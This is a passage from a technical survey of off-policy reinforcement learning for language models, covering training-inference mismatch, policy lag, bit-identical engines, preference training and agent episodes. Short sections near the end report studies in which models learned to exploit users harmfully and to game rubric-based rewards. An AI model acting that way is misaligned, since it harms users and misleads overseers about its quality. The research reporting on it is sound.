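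| 8-bit floating point, 4-bit KV cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, 4-bit integer KV cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The uncorrected runs collapsed even though they had no importance weights, which is good evidence that variance in the weights is not the only cause of collapse. Score centering also gives every token a weight of 1, so it differs from these runs only in removing drift. Training with it remained stable.

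But removing drift on average was not always enough. Uncapped token ratios also remove it on average, yet the run that used them in the harshest setting also ended below 5%. That was a single run, but the same method also failed with the smaller model at the largest offset, where each method had three runs. This is probably because uncapped ratios cancel drift only through rare tokens with very large weights. Drift remains in any batch that lacks such a token, but including one makes the gradient very noisy, so variance and bias are hard to separate for this method.

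Marek and Ryabinin conclude that drift causes the instability under mismatch. Their results support this for severe mismatch and short responses. They made the mismatch severe on purpose, because a mild one may take far more steps to cause a collapse than they could run. Such a delay could also explain why earlier reports disagree. Qiu and colleagues found 8-bit inference stable with token ratios alone, while Microsoft's team saw runs of its model MAI-Thinking-1 diverge with 16-bit inference, despite efforts to keep the mismatch small. But other differences between the systems could be responsible.

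The ranking changed when the data was stale. With new weights sent to the inference software only every 64 steps, score centering worked better combined with capped or masked token ratios than alone. PPO and DAPO were stable in this test but collapsed with low-precision inference. Each transfer of weights closes the gap due to policy lag, but the error from low precision returns immediately. Between transfers, π can move far from μ, which makes it matter more that the covariance comes from μ.

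### Gradients that repeat the previous step

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, studied policy lag by comparing each gradient gₜ with the one before it. The cosine similarity is

cₜ = (gₜ · gₜ₋₁) / (‖gₜ‖ × ‖gₜ₋₁‖)

It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The runs used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on MATH.

| Policy lag | Cosine similarity | Collapse |
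|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays near 0 | None |
| 8 | Spikes around step 180 | Around step 220 |
| 16 | Rises from about step 80 | Around step 150 |
| 32 | Swings widely | Around step 130 |

Independent noise would not produce this pattern, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Steps that point the same way also move the model farther. After 32 steps of equal length, the model is 32 step lengths from where it started if they all point the same way, but only 5.7 if they are all perpendicular to each other.

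Xu and colleagues attribute the similarity to a bias that depends on the previous update. The current batch came from an older model, so its gradient differs from the on-policy gradient by an amount that depends on how far the weights have moved since then. For small movements, they approximate this difference as a matrix multiplied by the previous gradient. If the product points in the same direction as the previous gradient, each step strengthens the next. Their theorem shows that this bias weakens a convergence guarantee, but that doesn't prove training will collapse.

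The learning-rate experiments by Song and colleagues, described earlier, also fit updates that move the model in a consistent direction. At a tenth of the learning rate, their runs took 10 times as many updates to collapse. If runs collapse once the model has moved a certain distance, steps in one direction would produce that factor of 10, while independent random steps would produce a factor of 100. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody has shown that collapse happens at a fixed distance, and successful learning also moves the model in a consistent direction.

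Variance could still trigger a collapse. If one response with a large weight moves the model in a poor direction, the next gradients from stale data may be similar enough to push it further that way.

Gradient Alignment Control (GAC) acts on the similarity directly. If |cₜ| is below a lower threshold, the update goes ahead unchanged. Above an upper threshold, the trainer skips the update. In between, it shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one:

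new gradient = (c_low / |cₜ|) × parallel part + perpendicular part

For example, if the similarity cₜ is 0.4 and the lower threshold c_low is 0.1, the projection shrinks the parallel part of the gradient to a quarter. The similarity falls to about 0.11, while the gradient keeps 92% of its length. GAC remained stable at large lags on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and matched synchronous training. Because the projection barely shortens the step in this range, GAC is a better test of the explanation than a lower learning rate would be. Skipped updates weaken the test because they slow training, as a lower learning rate does.

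### Reducing the mismatch at its source

Another way to test these explanations is to remove the difference between the two programs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* examines where that difference comes from. It measures the log-odds of each generated token, log(p/(1 − p)), in both programs. If ε is the training software's value minus the inference software's, and p is the token's probability in the training software, the token ratio is

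ρ = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

A difference of ε = 2 gives a ratio of 4.2 when p is 0.5, but only 1.06 when p is 0.99. In a dense model, ε stayed close to zero, as expected from 16-bit rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most values were also close to zero, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the programs chose different experts at more layers. So rounding accounts for the ordinary differences, and expert routing amplifies the rare extreme ones.

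The extreme values greatly increase the variance of uncapped ratios. In a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, the average squared token ratio was at least 22.9, compared with 1.01 in the running example. This is direct evidence for the variance explanation when training uses uncapped ratios. The paper's method, calibrated importance sampling, caps each ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, so the cap is tighter for tokens the model is more certain of. It had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models in the comparison.

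The measurements are less informative about drift. The median of ε was zero at every level of certainty, so a typical token's probability did not shift consistently in one direction. But drift depends on the whole distribution after each prefix, and errors in opposite directions after different prefixes could still push the model's weights the same way at every step.

A simple way to reduce rounding errors is to use 16-bit floating point (FP16) instead of bfloat16 in both programs, as Qi and colleagues proposed in 2025. Both formats take up 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision. The next number after 2 is about 2.002 in FP16 and 2.016 in bfloat16, so rounding errors near 2 are about eight times smaller in FP16. The disadvantage is that FP16 can't store numbers above 65,504, so the training software may need to rescale its calculations to avoid overflow. According to Marek and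 Ryabinin, FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

Ma and colleagues address the amplification by experts with rollout routing replay (R3), which makes the training software reuse the recorded expert choices. R3 halved the divergence in their measurements but had mixed effects on scores in the training runs described earlier. We can't use R3 to tell whether variance or bias matters more, because it should remove many of the extreme ratios but also makes the average distributions more similar, which reduces drift.

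### Bit-identical engines

Several groups have made the inference software and the trainer compute exactly the same probabilities. An early demonstration, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, used Qwen3 1.7B. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Google reported identical probabilities across 64 TPU chips. They fixed the order of additions within each chip, added partial results from different chips in a fixed order, and used the same final calculation in both programs. To find remaining differences, they compare the probabilities from generation with those the inference software computes when it processes the finished text again, and then with the trainer's. This shows whether a difference arises within the inference software or between the two programs.

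In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested how training changes when the two programs compute identical probabilities. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems for 300 steps without policy lag. With the unmodified programs, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 34.3% near step 220 and fell to 2.2% by step 300. A run that added TIS to the same programs also collapsed. With UniMatch, their system for making the two programs' probabilities bit-identical, training was still improving at step 300.

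In this setting, the mismatch caused the collapse. The failure with TIS suggests that very large token weights were not the main reason, since TIS caps them. But making the programs identical removes both drift and variance in the ratios, so the successful run doesn't show which was responsible.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, for tokens of similar entropy, the median mismatch between the programs was 65–96% of the median change from one update. They stress that the mismatch has a consistent sign. The log-ratio was negative on average over the tokens that the inference software generated, so the differences added up along a response. The size of this average was 7–10% of the mean absolute log-ratio during normal training and 51% when the collapse began.

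This average is negative whenever the policies differ, because it equals minus the KL divergence of π from μ, so a negative value is not evidence of drift. The rise to 51% could reflect a larger mismatch, because for small differences the KL divergence grows with the square of the log-ratios, while their mean absolute value grows only linearly.

### Policy lag without engine mismatch

Identical programs remove all off-policy effects only if training also waits for fresh data. In asynchronous training, the policy lag remains.

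*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for lag alone. Its method, REINFORCE Zero, from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact, aligns the programs and then weights each token by its full ratio π/μ, without clipping or rejecting any data. Training was stable for 20,000 updates. The mathematics runs used lags of 2 and 8, and the method also learned at a lag of 64 on tasks with tools. Each training step had 2.4 times the throughput of synchronous training with aligned programs. That comparison doesn't measure the speed-up over ordinary synchronous training, which doesn't have the overhead of alignment.

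Training length matters because a mild bias may take a long time to cause a collapse. A run of 20,000 updates is 50 times as long as the main VCPO runs. That run suggests that clipping is often needed because of differences between the programs rather than lag itself. Shen, Hu and colleagues explain that ratios from lag change smoothly, while ratios from mismatch between the programs fluctuate and cause trouble even with importance sampling. This fits large, irregular ratios better than drift, since uncapped token ratios cancel drift on average.

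REINFORCE Zero doesn't test sequence weights, because it never multiplies the token ratios together. If lag produces a χ² of 0.001 at every token, each token ratio has a second moment of 1.001, but the sequence weight of a 10,000-token response has a second moment of about 22,000. Aligning the programs removes their contribution to this product, but lag's contribution can still grow exponentially with length.

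Token ratios also leave the prefix and the later tokens uncorrected. These remaining biases did not cause a collapse in the reported runs, but the results don't show how much they reduced accuracy, or whether they would stay harmless at a lag of several hundred updates.

### The cost of alignment

Marek and Ryabinin argue that removing the mismatch completely is impractical because it would slow generation too much. The usual way to make the programs' results identical is to have them add numbers in the same order, which prevents each from using its fastest method. For example, when prompt lengths vary, the inference software can save time by splitting the attention calculation for long texts between groups of processors. Turning this off causes a 15–41% slowdown. The reported total slowdowns differ widely.

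| System | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, aligned by vLLM | 8.7% lower generation throughput |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, aligned by vLLM | Generation step within 10% of the fast version |
| IsoExec, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25% overhead |
| Agreed-order systems tested by Zhu and colleagues | Up to 91% lower training throughput |
| UniMatch | 0.98 to 1.04 times the normal step time |

Shen, Hu and colleagues report the two DeepSeek results, and vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) measured its overhead over 50 steps on eight H100 processors. The 91% is a worst case that includes the loss of some kinds of parallel processing, so it is not comparable with the figures for generation alone. Zhu and colleagues found that corrections in the algorithm also lengthened steps, by up to 47%, and left some mismatch.

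UniMatch avoids most of the overhead by making the order of additions irrelevant. Where possible, each processor computes complete results, so the system only has to collect them. Elsewhere, it converts partial results to integers before adding them. In the earlier rounding example, the order of additions determined whether 2 + 0.0078125 + 0.0078125 came to 2 or 2.015625. Multiplying by 128 turns these numbers into 256, 1 and 1, which add up to 258 in any order. Dividing by 128 then gives 2.015625.

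This largely answers the objection about speed, at least for the two models of about 30 billion parameters that Zhu and colleagues tested. It doesn't help developers who want to generate in 4-bit or 8-bit precision and train in 16-bit, because the two programs then differ by design. They can either compute the trainer's probabilities in the low precision too, or accept the mismatch and correct for it. Score centering is most useful in the second case.

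### Which explanation fits which case?

No single cause explains all the collapses. The table matches each kind of training to the explanation with the best support.

| Kind of training | Best-supported explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Little lag, low-precision inference, no weights or capped token ratios | Drift | Removing drift alone prevented collapse |
| Mixture-of-experts model with uncapped token ratios | Variance, probably with some drift | Rare differences in routing produce extreme ratios |
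| Stale data with sequence weights | Variance | A baseline chosen to reduce variance improved stability |
| Stale data with GRPO | Overshooting | Gradients became similar before the collapse |

A small change to Marek and Ryabinin's test would make drift and variance easier to separate. They added a fixed random offset to the inference weights. A second run could draw a new offset of the same size after every update. The mismatch at each step would be about as large and the token ratios about as variable, but the bias would point in a different direction each time and mostly cancel out. If only the run with the fixed offset collapsed, drift would be the cause. If both runs collapsed at about the same time, collapse would not require a persistent bias, and variance would be the more likely explanation.

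Running both versions three ways, with no weights, with token ratios and with sequence weights, would show whether the answer depends on the correction. The responses would need to be thousands of tokens long, because at 512 tokens the variance of a sequence weight may still be modest. Recording the similarity of successive gradients in the same runs would test for overshooting. A further set of runs at lags of 8, 64 and 256, with bit-identical programs and no offset, would show how much of the instability comes from lag alone.

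## Do the findings hold for preference training and long agent tasks?

Old data also slows learning when the reward comes from human preferences, but few controlled tests have been done, and those used short responses. Long agent episodes make the data more off-policy in several ways, although developers already train on them asynchronously.

### An early study of preference training

The main controlled study is *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025), which trained models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. To measure success precisely, it used a 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the pairs of summaries used to train a smaller reward model. It was also used to calculate the win rate, which is how often the trained models' summaries beat human-written ones.

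Each run made 256 updates, with 512 summaries per update. The researchers generated N mini-batches at a time, so the policy lag ranged from 0 to N − 1 updates. With PPO and a 410-million-parameter model, the win rate fell as N rose from 1 to 64, although N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. When the researchers plotted win rate against the model's drift from its starting point, all values of N followed roughly the same curve, so stale data slowed PPO's progress but did not change the trade-off between win rate and drift.

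The loss that best tolerated old data was Online DPO. The model writes two responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the better one (y⁺) and the worse one (y⁻), and training maximises

log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) )

Here σ is the logistic function and π_ref is the reference model. PPO did best on fresh data, but both PPO and RLOO did much worse on older data. Only Online DPO still learned reasonably well at N = 64. Imitating the better of two responses did not work as well, so the researchers suggest that the contrast between the two responses matters.

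Another possible reason is that the formula doesn't contain μ, so it has no importance weight that could become very large. Each update is also proportional to σ(−m), where m is the difference inside the brackets. This factor falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.05 at m = 3, so a pair has little further effect once the model clearly separates the two responses. The plain policy gradient has no such factor to limit updates from old, bad responses.

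Larger policy models tolerated stale data better. At 410 million parameters, the results at N = 16 and N = 32 were far from the best, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its best result even at N = 64. A larger reward model did not help.

The researchers then trained asynchronously with a lag of one update. On summaries, this performed as well as synchronous training and was about 25% faster with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They also trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B both ways. With GPT-4o as the judge, both versions beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, but asynchronous training took 38% less computing time. A more aggressive version on summaries, which trained on the best and worst of four responses, was 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training. It reached the same win rate but moved the model further from its starting point.

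The chatbot's responses averaged about 290 tokens. If χ² were 0.001 at every token, the second moment of the sequence weight would be only about 1.3 for a response of that length. The study therefore provides little evidence about preference training on long responses.

### Few later tests

The main later test used the same summarisation task. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, minimised

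( log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − R(y)/β + log Z )²

with log Z estimated from several responses to the same prompt. Like OAPL, this loss contains a log-ratio for the whole response but no importance weight. With a 410-million-parameter model, it reached a win rate of 0.86, the same as synchronous PPO, and it trained about five times as fast as asynchronous Online DPO.

They also varied the share of prompts for which training used only recently collected responses. The other prompts could use responses of any age.

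| Share using recent responses | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 0.80 |

Too much old data seems to have hurt, but three values are too few to show where the harm begins. The same work covers red-teaming, in which one model learns to find prompts that make another produce harmful text. This tests how well the first model learns to find failures, not whether training makes a model safer.

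Most later studies of staleness use rewards that a program can check. For example, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) follows Noukhovitch and colleagues in varying the number of updates per batch, from 8 to 128, but tests on mathematics. Work on safety training tends to focus on other topics. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which trains models to follow written safety policies, studies safety, usefulness, data filtering and the amount of data, but not policy lag. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, keeps its preference stage on-policy.

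Some developers already use off-policy data for preference training and agent tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines reasoning, agent and alignment tasks in one training stage and splits each large batch over several updates. For general requests, a reward model scores each response against a rubric written for that prompt. The report does not separate the effect of lag by task type.

### The penalty for leaving a reference model

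Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E_π[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the penalty is meant to prevent excessive drift. The best policy has the same form as for OAPL, with π_ref in place of μ. It is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β), so a response that is rare under the reference model needs a high reward to become common. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0. The best policy gives it a probability of 0.0027 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.1.

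Keeping rare responses rare helps when the reward model makes mistakes. A reward model learns from a particular set of responses and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a second off-policy problem and retrains the reward model with importance weights. Fresh rollouts alone would not solve this problem, because the old reward model would still score them.

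The penalty limits the policy's distance from π_ref, not from μ. It can make the effects of policy lag grow more slowly, but it does not correct for the lag or for differences between the probabilities computed by the training and inference software. Small penalties did not prevent collapse in the GSM8K and Countdown runs described earlier.

Many recent reasoning runs omit the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open-weight model, gives faster improvement as the reason. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs without a penalty, mostly on multi-turn tasks. The penalty may be less necessary when a program checks the final answer, because such a program is usually harder to exploit than a reward model. It may also hold the policy back if a good solution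 method is rare under π_ref. In preference training, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that the penalty greatly reduces exploitation of the reward model but restricts what the policy can learn.

Off-policy data also makes the penalty harder to estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that all the common implementations it examines are biased off-policy. An exact correction for a whole response would need the sequence weight, which has high variance.

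*DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies each token's KL penalty by its token ratio, which corrects for off-policy sampling of the token but not of the prefix before it. The ratio changes the gradient even on fresh data. If π gives a token a probability of 0.001 and π_ref gives it 0.1, the usual estimator pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of 99. With the token ratio included, the weight is log(100), or about 4.6.

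### Does stale data make models behave worse?

Experiments have shown that stale data can slow preference training and lower the win rate. In reasoning and agent tasks, it can also contribute to collapse. Any claim that it makes a model more harmful or dishonest is still an inference. A lower win rate on summaries means the gold model scored them lower, which is not evidence of more harmful or dishonest behavior.

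*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that on-policy training can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces. In one test environment, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to exploit users harmfully, while safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all. Stale data could weaken this protection if it contained harmful responses that the current model would no longer write. But stale data usually comes from the same model a few updates earlier, so the effect may be small.

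Behaviour can also get worse when training on fresh data. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even when a stronger model did the grading during training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. To show that staleness makes behaviour worse, an experiment would need to compare different lags with the same rewards and measure behaviour on separate prompts.

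### Why agent episodes are more off-policy

In an agent episode, the model's text alternates with output from tools or another environment. Lambert estimates that current agent training uses about a million environments and that large runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks. One of the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs allowed up to 250 turns per episode.

Like long responses, long episodes give the trainer more time to update the model. *Laminar* (2025) defines an episode's inherent staleness as the number of new model versions that appear between its start and its end. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this from the extra staleness that builds up while a finished episode waits for the trainer. A better queue can reduce the extra staleness, but not the inherent staleness caused by slow tools.

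More turns also mean more tokens from the model, and so more ratios in the sequence weight. The prefixes can diverge further too, because a small change to a command may produce completely different tool output, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that output. Token ratios don't correct for this difference between prefixes.

Tool output adds no ratios because, as noted earlier, its probability cancels. GLM-5's developers also leave it out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to imitate it. The tool output's probability cancels only if the environment has not changed. If a website has changed since the episode, its old output may mislead the model, but the token ratios won't show this.

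Saving episodes as text can create a further mismatch. When the trainer converts the text back into tokens, it may split a word differently than the model did. It then computes probabilities for tokens the model never chose. GLM-5's system avoids this by keeping the original tokens.

An episode that spans several model versions also makes it hard to separate policy lag from training–inference mismatch, because that requires the training software's token probabilities under each old version. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three exact ways to obtain them: saving old weights, running a separate model to compute the probabilities, or interrupting generation before each update. All three add overhead.

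A common shortcut is to estimate the missing probability from μ and π. If the estimate is √(μπ), both factors equal √(π/μ). Limiting one factor to 1.2 is then the same as limiting the full ratio, π/μ, to 1.44, so it still doesn't separate the two effects. Guan and colleagues use a moving average of recent model weights as an approximation that needs fewer resources.

Developers also limit staleness directly. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) allows a lag of only one step, because a longer lag may reduce accuracy. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) accepts an episode if enough of its tokens are fresh and masks the stale tokens at the beginning. This avoids discarding episodes that took a lot of compute to generate, but the remaining tokens still follow a stale prefix.

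### FlashREINFORCE's limit on whole episodes

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why a method should accept or reject whole episodes. Its method generates one episode per prompt, so no episode has to wait for others in a group. It uses the batch's mean reward as the baseline and weights each token by its own ratio. It averages over the tokens in each episode, so long and short episodes have equal weight.

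The argument starts from a version of the classical bound on the surrogate's error, which adds up the drift at each position instead of using one maximum for all of them:

|J(π) − J(μ) − L(π)| ≤ 2A(Σₜ εₜ)² ≤ A T² κ̄

Here A is the largest possible absolute advantage under μ, and εₜ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at position t. κₜ is the largest KL divergence between them at position t after any prefix, and κ̄ is the average of κₜ over the episode. The chance that the policies have reached different prefixes before token t is at most the sum of the earlier distances. The error at token t is at most 4Aεₜ times that sum, and adding these errors over all positions gives the first bound. Tool output adds nothing to these sums if the environment is the same for both policies.

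The error therefore depends on drift over the whole episode, and masking one token does not change the prefixes of later tokens. Computing κ̄ would require every possible prefix, so Hu and colleagues instead average DPPO's two-group KL divergence over the episode. Write p for the probability of a generated token under μ and q for its probability under π. They keep an episode only if

(1/T) Σₜ [ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ δ

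A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 adds 0.18 to the sum. With δ = 0.001 and no other changes, the rule would reject a 1,000-token episode only if it contained at least six such tokens.

The bound motivates the rule but does not guarantee improvement. With A = 1 and κ̄ = 0.001, the bound is below 1 only for episodes of up to 31 tokens, and at 8,192 tokens it is about 67,000. Hu and colleagues note that an accepted episode's full KL divergence can exceed the limit, because the two-group measure can miss part of the divergence, as it can in DPPO.

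### FlashREINFORCE's results

The agent experiments covered mathematics with a Python tool and ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with up to 50 actions.

| Task and model | GRPO | FlashREINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Python tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.3% | 37.0% |
| Python tool, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.3% | 67.1% |
| ALFWorld, familiar settings, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.6% | 98.3% |
| ALFWorld, new settings, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.8% | 96.5% |

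On the 30-billion-parameter model, FlashREINFORCE had a lag of about 8, compared with about 1 for GRPO. The smaller model, which had access to Python, stopped calling it within about 200 updates under GRPO but still made 3.25 calls per episode after 600 updates under FlashREINFORCE. The ALFWorld results for GRPO come from an earlier study with synchronous training.

Rejecting whole episodes explains only part of these gains. After 1,000 updates, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 66.5% with rejection and 64.0% without it, and both versions still used the tool. In a long mathematics run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.7% with rejection and 30.6% without it after about 5,900 updates. Rejection may affect very few responses. In another mathematics run, it removed 0.13% of them.

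Hu and colleagues also applied the same limit of 0.001 to single tokens, and training collapsed by update 1,237. The version that judged whole responses was stable for 2,160 updates. But the limit is much stricter for single tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.36, the value is 0.0034, so the token rule would mask that token, while the response rule could keep the entire response. The two versions therefore differ in how much data they discard as well as in whether they judge tokens or responses.

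Some failures in agent training occur without stale data. When Hu and colleagues weighted every token equally, rather than every episode, the share of responses that reached the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% in about 150 updates. Failed episodes were longer than successful ones, so their negative advantages dominated the update.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a similar problem with tool calls. Suppose six of ten equally long episodes succeed, with advantages of +0.4 for successes and −0.6 for failures. If each success has 20 tool-call tokens and each failure has 40, the total credit for those tokens is 48 − 96 = −48. Training then discourages tool use even though most episodes succeed.

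Other methods have worked on tasks with tools. Huang and colleagues matched synchronous training at a lag of 2, Li and colleagues improved search results with selective importance sampling, and REINFORCE Zero learned at a lag of 64. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also generates one episode per prompt but trains a value model to estimate the expected reward as the episode proceeds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can assign credit more precisely across turns. But in *Li²SAO* (2026), a reproduction of single-rollout training without the value model's large pretraining stage learned more slowly than GRPO at first.

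The longest ALFWorld episodes in the FlashREINFORCE tests had 16,384 tokens, including the environment's text. Hu and colleagues leave longer tasks, such as operating a computer's desktop, to future work.
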